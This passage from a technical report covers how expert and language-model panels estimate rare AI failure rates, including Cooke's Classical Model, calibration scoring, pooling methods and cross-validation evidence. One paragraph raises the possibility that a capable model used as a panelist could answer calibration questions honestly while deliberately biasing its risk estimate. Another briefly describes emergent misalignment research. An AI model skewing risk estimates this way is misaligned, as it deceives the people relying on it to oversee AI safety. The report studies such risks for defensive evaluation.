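Jackson and colleagues did not run a scored panel. They call calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved challenge and argue that researchers rely on expert judgment partly because existing evaluations measure the wrong things. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends structured elicitation with calibration. AI developers already have much of the data needed for calibration, since any unpublished failure rate could be used for a seed question.

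### The record of AI experts and skilled forecasters

The best evidence on accuracy comes from forecasts of AI progress and other world events. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

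Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated progress more than others did. This is a reason for caution about forecasts that depend on future capabilities, such as how often people will give agents difficult tasks. It does not imply that the same people would underestimate failure rates, because a more capable model may fail more or less often.

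The tournament also provides little information about skill with very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 38 events a 0.1% chance, and none happens. If the true chance of each had been 1%, there would still have been a 68% chance of seeing none. Checking whether events given a 0.1% chance happen about once in 1,000 times takes thousands of forecasts. A seed question about a measured rate is much more efficient, because its answer is measured from thousands or millions of runs.

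The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey wave from May and June 2026, which included questions about some very unlikely events. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. Nobody can score these answers yet, and if 2030 passes without such a catastrophe, that will hardly help distinguish a good estimate of 0.08% from a bad one.

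LEAP's answers are also hard to reconcile with those of the 272-expert Delphi study. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance to their top level of harm from just one of their 24 risks. That level has the same $100 billion threshold for financial damage, but its threshold for deaths is more than a million instead of 50. The questions differed, since the Delphi study also counted damage to institutions, and it reported means instead of medians. Still, a panel's answer may depend heavily on how the analyst asks the question.

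Two episodes in LEAP show how much wording matters. One question asked when a major government would restrict the initial public release of an AI system. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models were already public. The Forecasting Research Institute also revised its report after an error involving a question framed as a prediction of other people's judgments, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. Target questions about AI failures need equally exact rules for what counts.

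Forecasting the results of safety experiments is closer to estimating failure rates, but few such forecasts exist. One example concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more broadly. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. One experiment, which researchers may have publicized because it was surprising, cannot establish how accurate experts usually are, but it does suggest that their ranges for unfamiliar behaviors should be wide.

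### Panels of language models

Language models could answer far more questions than human experts have time for, and their general forecasting record is now strong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on a continuing set of forecasting questions. But in another 2026 contest, reported in *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters beat the leading AI entrants on 99 questions.

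Lorenz and Fritz tested language models on a task closer to risk estimation. They gave a model five expert roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and asked it to predict how often various AI agents had succeeded on three cybersecurity benchmarks. For each prediction, they showed the panel all the results except the one it had to predict. Analysts could write seed questions for human experts in the same way. For the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average prediction had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rate, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

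The models did more than recall published scores, since their errors on Cybench were about three to four times as large when they weren't given the other agents' scores. But they also relied on the agents' identities. When the agents and benchmarks were anonymized, the correlation on two of the benchmarks fell below zero. A panel may therefore do much worse on a new system that doesn't resemble any familiar one.

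A high correlation does not mean that the estimates are correct. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, whatever the slope of the line. Calibration requires the predicted rates to match the observed ones, and ranges with a stated confidence of 90% to contain the truth about 90% of the time. Two invented panels show the difference:

| True failures per million | Panel A's estimate | Panel B's estimate |
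|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correlation with the truth | 1.00 | 0.996 |

Panel A's estimates are always ten times too high. Panel B does not distinguish the three rarest failures, and its estimate for the rarest is 100 times too high. Its estimates still correlate almost perfectly with the true rates because the largest rate dominates the calculation. Average errors in percentage points have a similar weakness. An error of five points is small for a success rate of 40%, but it is 50,000 times a failure rate of one in a million.

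Lorenz and Fritz also tested calibration by grouping similar predictions and comparing each group's average with its observed success rate. On two of the benchmarks, each agent had attempted only 40 tasks, too few to distinguish small calibration errors from chance. On the third, with 1,507 tasks per agent, the five models they tested had calibration errors of 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points, while chance would rarely produce more than 0.6. The panelists' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as confidence intervals. An analyst would therefore have to correct them before using them to set an upper limit on a failure rate.

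Language models' estimates have also differed from human experts', especially for quantities without an upper limit. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. The correct answers aren't known, so neither panel's estimates can be used to judge the other's.

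A panel of language models can also agree on a mistake. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware questions, the instructions listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay and a payment rate of 30%. The question was about the average ransom among those who pay, but four of the five Claude panelists started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. The fifth correctly started from the average ransom and estimated $575,000, but lowered this to $275,000 after seeing the panel's average. Clearer wording fixed the problem. Giving the panelists different roles had added little independence, because changing the underlying model affected the estimates about twice as much as changing the role.

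Jackson and colleagues warn that an AI used to estimate AI risk may share the blind spots of the system it is judging, and that a sufficiently capable model might deliberately bias its answers. Analysts can test for shared blind spots by giving language models the same unpublished seed questions as human experts. Deliberate bias is harder to rule out, because a model could answer the seed questions honestly and distort only its answer to the target question.

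## Scoring the experts and pooling their answers

After the experts answer, the analyst decides how much each answer should count and combines them into one estimate. Equal weighting gives each of n experts a weight of 1/n. Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who did well on the seed questions. Its best-known form is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. In this model, an expert's weight is the product of two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for information.

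### Statistical accuracy

An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If the percentiles are accurate, the true answers to many questions will fall into the intervals in these proportions:

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Write s₁ to s₄ for the proportions observed on the seed questions. The relative information measures how far they are from the expected ones:

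I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

I(s, p) is zero when the two sets of proportions match, and an interval with no true answers adds nothing to the sum. With M seed questions, the analyst calculates 2M × I(s, p). If the expert's percentiles are accurate and the questions are independent, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability, under these conditions, of a value at least as large as the one observed.

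Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions:

| Expert | True answers in each interval | 2M × I(s, p) | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| B | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 19.1 | 0.0003 |
| C | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 3.56 | 0.31 |

For A, the calculation is 20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)] = 1.50. C's score means that an expert with perfectly accurate percentiles would do at least this badly about 31% of the time.

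Half of the true answers were above B's 95th percentile, but only one in 20 should be. If the seed questions are about failure rates, B badly underestimates risk. An expert with counts of 5, 4, 1 and 0 would overestimate risk to the same degree and get the same score. The analyst should therefore also check the direction of the errors.

### Information

An expert can do well on statistical accuracy by giving very wide ranges, which are of little use. The information score rewards narrower ones. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the calculation for each question:

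1. Find the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, if known. Extend it at each end, usually by 10% of its width.
2. Choose a background distribution over this range. A uniform background spreads probability evenly over the values, and a log-uniform one spreads it evenly over their logarithms.
3. Find the shares of the background, r₁ to r₄, that lie in the expert's four intervals.
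4. Calculate 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄).

The expert's information score is the average over the seed questions.

The choice of background matters a great deal for rare failures. Suppose the panel's answers to a question run from one in 100 million to one in 100. One expert's percentiles are 0.0000001, 0.000001 and 0.00001, and another's are 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, so both ranges span a factor of 100. A log-uniform background gives the experts similar scores, 0.87 and 0.91. A uniform background gives them 6.6 and 0.5, so the first expert would get a far larger weight just for giving low estimates. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, recommends the log-uniform background when experts reason in orders of magnitude.

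### From scores to weights

Write C for an expert's statistical accuracy, Inf for the information score and α for a cutoff. The weight before scaling is

w = C × Inf if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst then divides each weight by the total. Suppose the information scores in the example are 0.7 for A, 1.9 for B and 1.3 for C, and the cutoff is 0.05, which excludes B. The products for A and C are 0.48 and 0.41, so their weights are about 54% and 46%. Equal weighting would have given each expert, including B, a third.

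B had the highest information score, but would have received only 0.06% of the weight even without a cutoff. Statistical accuracy affects the weights more than information does because it varies much more. Halving the width of an expert's ranges adds only about 0.6 to the information score, while a few more true answers outside those ranges can cut statistical accuracy by a factor of 100. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* reports scores for a real panel of 11 experts who assessed the risk that Asian carp would invade Lake Erie. Their information scores on the seed questions ranged from 0.61 to 1.47, a factor of 2.4. Their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.000002 to 0.76, a factor of almost 400,000.

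Analysts can set the cutoff at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or low enough to include everyone. They can also treat the pooled answer as one more expert, score it on the seed questions, and choose the cutoff that gives it the highest combined score. Cooke reports that this last method typically gives weight to only one or two experts. In the carp study, it gave all the weight to the expert with the highest statistical accuracy, although two others had a higher product of the two scores.

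A fixed cutoff can also exclude most of a panel. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies up to 2006 scored below 0.05. When every expert scores very badly, the formula may give all the weight to the least bad one. Hanea and Nane consider equal weighting much better in that case.

### How the score rewards honesty

With a cutoff above zero, the weight is an "asymptotically strictly proper" scoring rule. This means that over a long series of questions, experts maximize their expected score if and only if they give the percentiles they believe. The proof assumes that experts treat the questions as independent, and with ten questions the result is only approximate.

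The incentive also applies only to answers the analyst will score, so an engineer who wants a product released could still give a low estimate for the target. Mixing the seed questions with the targets makes this harder. Hanea and Nane note that experts may not be able to tell seed questions about future results from the targets.

Simpler rules that score each forecast separately can also reward honesty, but they don't necessarily favor experts whose probabilities are accurate. Cooke compares two forecasters who each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% equally often. For the first, it rains exactly as often as predicted, while for the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, but the quadratic score, a standard rule, scores the second forecaster higher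 (0.835 versus 0.665) because those forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. An analyst who needs to use the probabilities as stated would do better with the first forecaster.

### What ten questions can distinguish

Ten questions are enough to tell A from B, but not A from C. If one of the two true answers above C's 95th percentile had been slightly lower, C's counts would have been 1, 3, 5 and 1. C's statistical accuracy would have risen from 0.31 to 0.71, and C's weight from 46% to 66%. If one more true answer had been above C's 95th percentile, C's statistical accuracy would have fallen to 0.06 and the weight to 15%.

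Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, calculated how often the score identifies a severely overconfident expert, one whose 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time. With ten seed questions, a cutoff of 0.05 excludes this expert only 54% of the time. The same cutoff would exclude a perfectly calibrated expert about 3% of the time. The overconfident expert outscores the perfectly calibrated one 14% of the time.

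High scores are especially hard to compare. No expert can score more than 0.83 on ten questions, because ten true answers can't fall into the intervals in exactly the expected proportions. The chi-squared distribution is also a poor approximation with so few questions. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts give identical 90% ranges but score 0.83 and 0.39. The second expert scores lower only because four of their medians are exactly right, and the method counts a true answer equal to the median as below it. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a typical one-day workshop, instead of the eight to ten that Cooke originally suggested.

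### Averaging distributions or percentiles

The Classical Model pools the experts' answers by taking a weighted average of their probability distributions. The pooled probability that the failure rate falls in a given range is the weighted average of the probabilities the experts give that range. Another method averages the experts' 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles separately. When the rates differ by orders of magnitude, it makes sense to average the logarithms of the percentiles.

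Suppose that A and C, with weights of 54% and 46%, disagree about the target:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Expert C | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Averaging distributions | 0.00000012 | 0.0000072 | 0.00079 |
| Averaging percentiles | 0.00000083 | 0.0000083 | 0.000083 |

The two methods give similar medians, but averaging distributions gives a 95th percentile almost ten times as high because it includes the possibility that C is right and the rate is near one in 1,000. Averaging percentiles produces a range as narrow as each expert's own, so it leaves out the uncertainty added by their disagreement.

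Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call averaging percentiles "a very common and rather severe mistake". If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. But Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) show in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that averaging percentiles on an ordinary scale gives the same mean as averaging distributions, but a smaller variance, and can produce a better forecast even when the averaged distribution is already overconfident. Yu, Taylor and Meng point out in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that averaging distributions can produce ranges that are too wide.

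In practice, overconfidence has been the bigger problem with averaged percentiles. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2023) tested the methods on the seed questions from 49 studies. The statistical accuracy of averaged percentiles fell below 0.05 in 28 studies. That of averaged distributions fell below 0.05 in only two studies with equal weights and three with performance weights. Averaging the distributions is therefore normally the better choice for an analyst who needs an upper limit on a failure rate.

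### Averaging very different estimates

Some panels give only a single estimate each, and the analyst then has to choose between kinds of average. Suppose five experts estimate a failure rate as 0.0000001, 0.000001, 0.000001, 0.00001 and 0.01:

| Method | Pooled rate | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.002 | About 2,000 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0000063 | About 6 |
| Median | 0.000001 | 1 |

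The geometric mean of the five estimates is the fifth root of their product, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. For small probabilities, it gives almost the same result as averaging the log odds, another common method.

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if any one of the experts could be right and the analyst wants the expected number of failures. If each expert is equally likely to be right, there is a one-in-five chance that the rate is 0.01, and this alone gives the next use a 0.2% chance of failing. But the mean is a poor guide to what will usually happen, because there is a four-in-five chance that the rate is so low that a million uses will produce ten failures or fewer on average.

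Adding more experts may not make the arithmetic mean more reliable. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that the errors in experts' single-number estimates appear to have very fat tails, meaning that huge errors are fairly common. Averages of such estimates may never converge, because one new extreme answer can outweigh all the others.

The geometric mean is suitable if the experts are all estimating the same rate and are equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor. That is hard to believe in this example, because four of the estimates are within a factor of ten of one in a million, while the fifth is 10,000 times higher. The geometric mean also gives a very low estimate as much influence as a very high one. If the lowest estimate had been one in a trillion, the geometric mean would have fallen tenfold, while the other two results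 would hardly have changed. If any expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero.

The median is best when the extreme answer is probably a mistake, such as a misread question, because the median would be the same if the highest estimate were 0.5 instead of 0.01. The drawback is that a high estimate has just as little effect when the expert has noticed a real danger. Before choosing a method, the analyst should ask the expert who gave the extreme answer to explain it.

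The choice between the geometric and arithmetic mean can matter more than the weights. Switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean multiplies the result by more than 300, while raising the fifth expert's weight from 20% to 54% would multiply the arithmetic mean by only 2.7. A weight of zero is the exception, because excluding the fifth expert would reduce the arithmetic mean from 0.002 to 0.000003. With ten seed questions, one or two answers could decide whether the expert is excluded.

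### The choice in nuclear safety

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to make this choice when it estimated how often pipes break in nuclear power plants. Its *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes the process. Twelve experts discussed the technical issues as a group, made their estimates individually, and could revise them after seeing the panel's preliminary results. The staff then pooled the final estimates by averaging them.

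Discussion led the experts to broad agreement about what causes pipes to break, but their estimates still differed by orders of magnitude. The pooling method affected the pooled results more than anything else the staff varied. For one size of large break in boiling water reactors, the arithmetic mean of the experts' mean estimates was 0.00026 a year, about 41 times the geometric mean. The gap was largely due to one expert, who thought that cracks in certain large pipes would lead directly to a major break and gave a frequency about 100 times higher than the others did.

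The staff used geometric means for their main results, partly to prevent one person from dominating. Brothers (2005) supported this choice in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, arguing that the experts' knowledge might not be equally relevant and that overestimating a risk can waste resources. The NRC's advisory committee pointed out that the results were less cautious than those from averaging distributions, as earlier nuclear studies had done. In the final report, the staff declined to recommend one set of estimates for every purpose.

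Past accidents could not show which mean was more accurate. For the smallest breaks in boiling water reactors, the observed frequency was 0.00055 a year, while the geometric mean of the experts' estimates was 0.00065 and the arithmetic mean was 0.0014. The geometric mean was closer, but the two means differed only by a factor of about two. No larger breaks had occurred, so the estimates that differed by a factor of 41 could not be checked against an observed frequency. An analyst estimating rare AI failures is likely to have the same problem.

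Discussion is still worthwhile because it can bring out facts that only one expert knows and reveal when someone has misread a question. Brothers describes research on whether discussion improves estimates as confusing and often contradictory. One sensible order is for experts to answer the seed questions alone, so that their scores reflect individual skill, then discuss the evidence about the target, and finally answer the target question alone.

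### Experts who rely on the same evidence

Agreement among experts is much stronger evidence if they reached their conclusions independently. Brothers gives an example in which the initial probability of rain is 50% and every forecaster says 55%. A Bayesian analyst who treats each forecast as new evidence multiplies the odds of rain by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, for each one. Two forecasters raise the probability to 60%, and ten raise it to 88%. This is higher than any forecaster's figure but reasonable if each has separate evidence, whereas the probability should stay near 55% if all ten used the same weather data.

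AI experts often rely on the same published evaluations, and engineers at one company may see the same internal test results. Their estimates can therefore be wrong in the same direction. Suppose that each expert's error on a base-10 logarithmic scale has a standard deviation of 1, which means that errors of a factor of ten are common. If any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, then n experts are worth

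n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. The same formula gives the effective sample size of a test whose runs come in correlated groups. With five independent experts, the average of the logarithms has a 95% margin of error of a factor of about 7.5 in either direction. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and the margin is a factor of 33. Even an unlimited number of such experts could not reduce it below a factor of 24.

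The Classical Model does not estimate this correlation. Averaging distributions avoids the worst mistake, which is to narrow the pooled range just because more experts agree. But three colleagues who share one view still receive three weights, which together can outweigh an expert with separate evidence. An analyst could ask the colleagues for a joint answer or divide one expert's weight among them.

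Ten seed questions are also too few to show how strongly the experts' errors are correlated. If two experts' errors have an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. Five experts could then provide as much information as anywhere from about one independent expert to five or more. The analyst should therefore ask the experts which data and models they used, and repeat the calculation with several plausible correlations.

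## How well performance weighting has worked

Performance weighting is worth the extra work only if experts who do well on the seed questions also do better on questions not used to set their weights. Researchers have usually tested this by holding back some seed questions. In most of those tests, performance weights beat equal weights, mainly because they produce narrower ranges. Very few studies have checked experts' answers to the target questions against what later happened.

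### Tests on held-out questions

If an analyst sets the weights and scores the pooled answers on the same questions, the result will look too good. Cross-validation avoids this by splitting the seed questions into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set for scoring the pooled answers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, applied it to 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. For a study with ten seed questions, the procedure has four steps:

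1. Choose eight questions for training. There are 45 ways to do this.
2. For each choice, calculate performance weights from the experts' answers to the eight questions.
3. Pool the answers to the other two questions, once with these weights and once with equal weights. Multiply each pool's statistical accuracy by its information score.
4. Average the products over the 45 choices, and divide the average for performance weights by the average for equal weights.

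A ratio above 1 favors performance weights, and 26 of the 33 studies had a ratio above 1. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more studies favoring performance weights would be about 0.001. The geometric mean of the ratios was 1.44. The ratios ranged from 0.44, for a panel on surgical procedures, to 7.5, for a panel on errors by flight crews.

The typical ratio was 3.36 on the questions that set the weights, so much of the apparent advantage disappeared in the held-out tests. A panel on invasive species in the Great Lakes is an extreme case. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that the nine experts' statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 to less than one in 100 million. Performance weighting kept only two of them and raised the pool's statistical accuracy from 0.044 to 0.93. But the held-out ratio for this panel was 1.02, practically a tie.

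The result also depends on how many questions go into the training set:

| Share of seed questions used for training | Wins for performance weights (of 33) | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 | 1.53 |

Colson and Cooke prefer 80% training sets because the weights are then fairly stable and close to those the full study would use. With small training sets, one or two answers can decide which experts get the weight. When they averaged over all training-set sizes, performance weights won in 23 studies. This is weaker evidence, but a result at least this strong would still be unlikely by chance (a probability of 0.018).

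*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the database to 49 studies. Performance weights did better in 42 of them, with a typical ratio of 1.63. If the results for the first 33 studies did not change, performance weights must have done better in all 16 new studies.

### Narrower ranges, with some loss of accuracy

The ratio combines a loss in statistical accuracy with a gain in information. On held-out questions, statistical accuracy in the 49 studies averaged 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. The information score was about twice as high with performance weights, which Cooke and colleagues say corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. Multiplying twice the information by four-fifths of the accuracy gives a ratio of about 1.6, close to the observed 1.63.

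Cooke and colleagues regard the loss of accuracy as modest, since even a perfectly accurate expert would average about 0.5 over many questions. But overconfidence is hard to detect with only two questions. On a two-question test, a pool whose 90% ranges contained the truth 90% of the time would average about 0.56, while a pool whose ranges contained it only about 74% of the time would average 0.43, assuming the truth fell above and below the ranges equally often. Many studies had larger test sets, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the performance-weighted ranges were somewhat too narrow.

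This may be a bad tradeoff for an upper limit on a failure rate, because if the pooled 95th percentile is too low, a developer may release a system that is more dangerous than the estimate implies. An analyst should calculate the limit with both performance weights and equal weights, and needs a good reason to rely on the lower result. Colson and Cooke suggest equal weights may be the better choice for a panel in which performance weights do better on the training questions but worse in cross-validation.

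The gain in single-number forecasts is also smaller than it first appears. Cooke and colleagues used the simple average of the experts' medians as their benchmark. Its typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool's median. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging the experts' distributions instead of their medians. The weights themselves reduced the typical error by a factor of only about 1.13, measured on the same questions used to set them.

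Held-out tests by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues give better evidence that performance weighting improves accuracy. According to Colson and Cooke, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of the predictions in those tests. But weighting is unlikely to make a panel's average reliable if the experts give only single numbers, because the fat-tailed errors that Cooke found can distort averages under any weighting.

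### Whether experts really differ

Only about a quarter of the experts in the 33 studies had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. But about two-thirds of the panels had at least two experts above 0.05, so there were usually accurate experts to give more weight to.

A low score could still be bad luck, since a person may be tired or get an unsuitable set of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested what they call the random expert hypothesis, the idea that experts in a panel differ only by luck. For each seed question in a study, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers among its members, so that each shuffled "expert" was a mixture of real ones. They repeated this 1,000 times for each study and compared the shuffled panels with the real one.

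Suppose one expert in a panel of five consistently gives sound ranges and the other four give ranges that are far too narrow. After shuffling, each expert has sound ranges for only about a fifth of the questions, so probably none of them scores well. The real panel will therefore have a higher average score than most of the shuffled ones. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average score would be typical of the shuffled panels.

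The real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the median of its shuffled panels in 42 of the 49 studies. In 20 studies, it was above the 95th percentile. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies on average, and the probability of 20 or more by chance is less than one in a trillion. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the random expert hypothesis may still be true in about a fifth of the studies. Real and shuffled panels also tended to differ more when there were more seed questions.

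This is strong evidence that experts differ in skill, at least within one set of questions. Equal weights could still be at least as good as performance weights, although Cooke and colleagues argue that this is possible only if the hypothesis is true. Ten questions can be too few to identify the best experts, and averaging a whole panel can cancel errors that remain when one or two people get all the weight. Equal weights did better on held-out questions in seven of the 49 studies.

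The choice of questions may matter more than the choice of experts. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analyzed 6,761 forecasts with known answers and found that differences between questions accounted for more of the variation than differences between experts.

In the 49 studies, performance weighting did best when the panel included a very good expert. The typical held-out ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 when it was lower. The number of experts and seed questions made less difference. An analyst recruiting a panel should therefore look for candidates who have already shown they can state their uncertainty well.

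Reputation is a poor guide to which experts perform well. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review cites research in which experts' rankings of one another matched their experience and publication records but not their performance on questions with known answers.

### The dispute over equal weights

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether performance weights keep their advantage on questions not used to set them. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40.

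Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants* that this test is unfair to performance weights. When the analyst removes a question, the experts who answered it badly gain weight, and the analyst then tests the pool on that question.

Cooke later illustrated the problem with ten coin tosses, five heads and five tails. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. The ten tosses fit both experts equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pool gives heads 50%. Removing one tail leaves five heads and four tails, a result four times as likely under the first expert's probability as under the second's. The first expert then gets 80% of the weight, and the pool gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%, as it would a removed head.

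The example exaggerates the problem, because an exactly even split is the worst case. Removing one toss at a time is a fair test of weights based on nine tosses, when averaged over all the sequences that independent tosses could produce. This is only roughly true for the Classical Model, which scores an expert's answers as a set.

Cooke also took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each, split the questions in half, and tested the weights from each half on the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. The probability of this by chance would be about 0.001 if the comparisons were independent, but both halves of a study come from the same experts. Performance weights won both halves in nine studies, lost both in two, and won one half in the other two. Excluding those two ties, the probability of at least nine wins in 11 studies by chance is about 0.03.

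Eggstaff and colleagues ran the most exhaustive test, trying every split of the seed questions in 62 studies. Performance weights won in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke combined that collection with their own, removed the overlaps, and counted 54 wins in 73 studies. They found small errors in the Eggstaff code and corrected them for their own analysis, but had not recalculated the earlier results.

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objected more generally that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because a reliable and valid measure of substantive expertise is so hard to construct. Cooke (2015), in a response with the same title, pointed out that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on expert performance.

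Those data show a benefit on held-out seed questions, so the reply is good. But the scores measure how well people state their uncertainty, and an engineer who understands a system thoroughly can still give ranges that are too narrow. Bolger and Rowe's concern is still relevant when the target question requires knowledge that the seed questions don't test.

Most of the favorable results come from Cooke and frequent collaborators, which is a reason for some caution, especially since tests by outsiders gave mixed results. But the data are public, and Cooke checked half of Clemen's results and got the same numbers, so the disagreement is mostly about how to design the test.

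### Too few seed questions, and seeds that share a cause

Even if performance weighting works well on average, the weights in a particular study may be unreliable. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a 2018 panel on melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of the questions for training. Eight experts received weight under at least one of these choices, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the choice. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any specific set of weights.

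For the same reason, one study can't show which kind of weighting is more accurate. Cooke calculated that it would take 90 studies, each with ten seed questions, to distinguish a pool whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time from one whose ranges contain it 80% of the time. Performance and equal weights typically differ in accuracy by about this much.

Seed questions can also be less informative than their number suggests. The statistical accuracy score assumes that they are independent, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, as Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. One shared surprise can then put many true answers outside an expert's ranges. In simulations, a cutoff of 0.05 excluded up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. In three real studies,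 Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions were only as informative as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Adding more seed questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. In Calleo's model, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions.

Seed questions about AI failures could easily have this problem. Suppose all ten concern one new model that turns out to be much safer than anyone expected. Every expert's estimates will be too high on most of the questions, and a single surprise will make them all seem badly calibrated. The analyst should take seed questions from several models and several kinds of failure, and check whether the experts' errors on related questions go in the same direction.

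Performance weighting is also weaker when the seed questions don't resemble the target. In their 2018 review, Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge seeds, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people, and experts' scores on them don't predict performance in their own field.

How analysts question experts may matter too. The same review notes that experts in a large World Health Organization study performed worse than those in the 33 studies. Analysts questioned the WHO experts remotely, but in almost all the other studies they did it in person. Remote questioning may not be the cause, but a developer running a panel by video call can't assume it will do as well as the published ones.

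### Other scores and other kinds of panel

Recent work suggests that formulas other than the Classical Model's can also set weights well. Nane and Cooke found that weights based on a version of the continuous ranked probability score were competitive with the Classical Model's on both statistical accuracy and the size of forecast errors. This score rewards distributions that put most of their probability close to the true answer, but it is insensitive to location bias, the tendency to be consistently too high or too low. The Classical Model penalizes this bias more heavily, which is an advantage for rare failures because consistently underestimating them is a serious danger.

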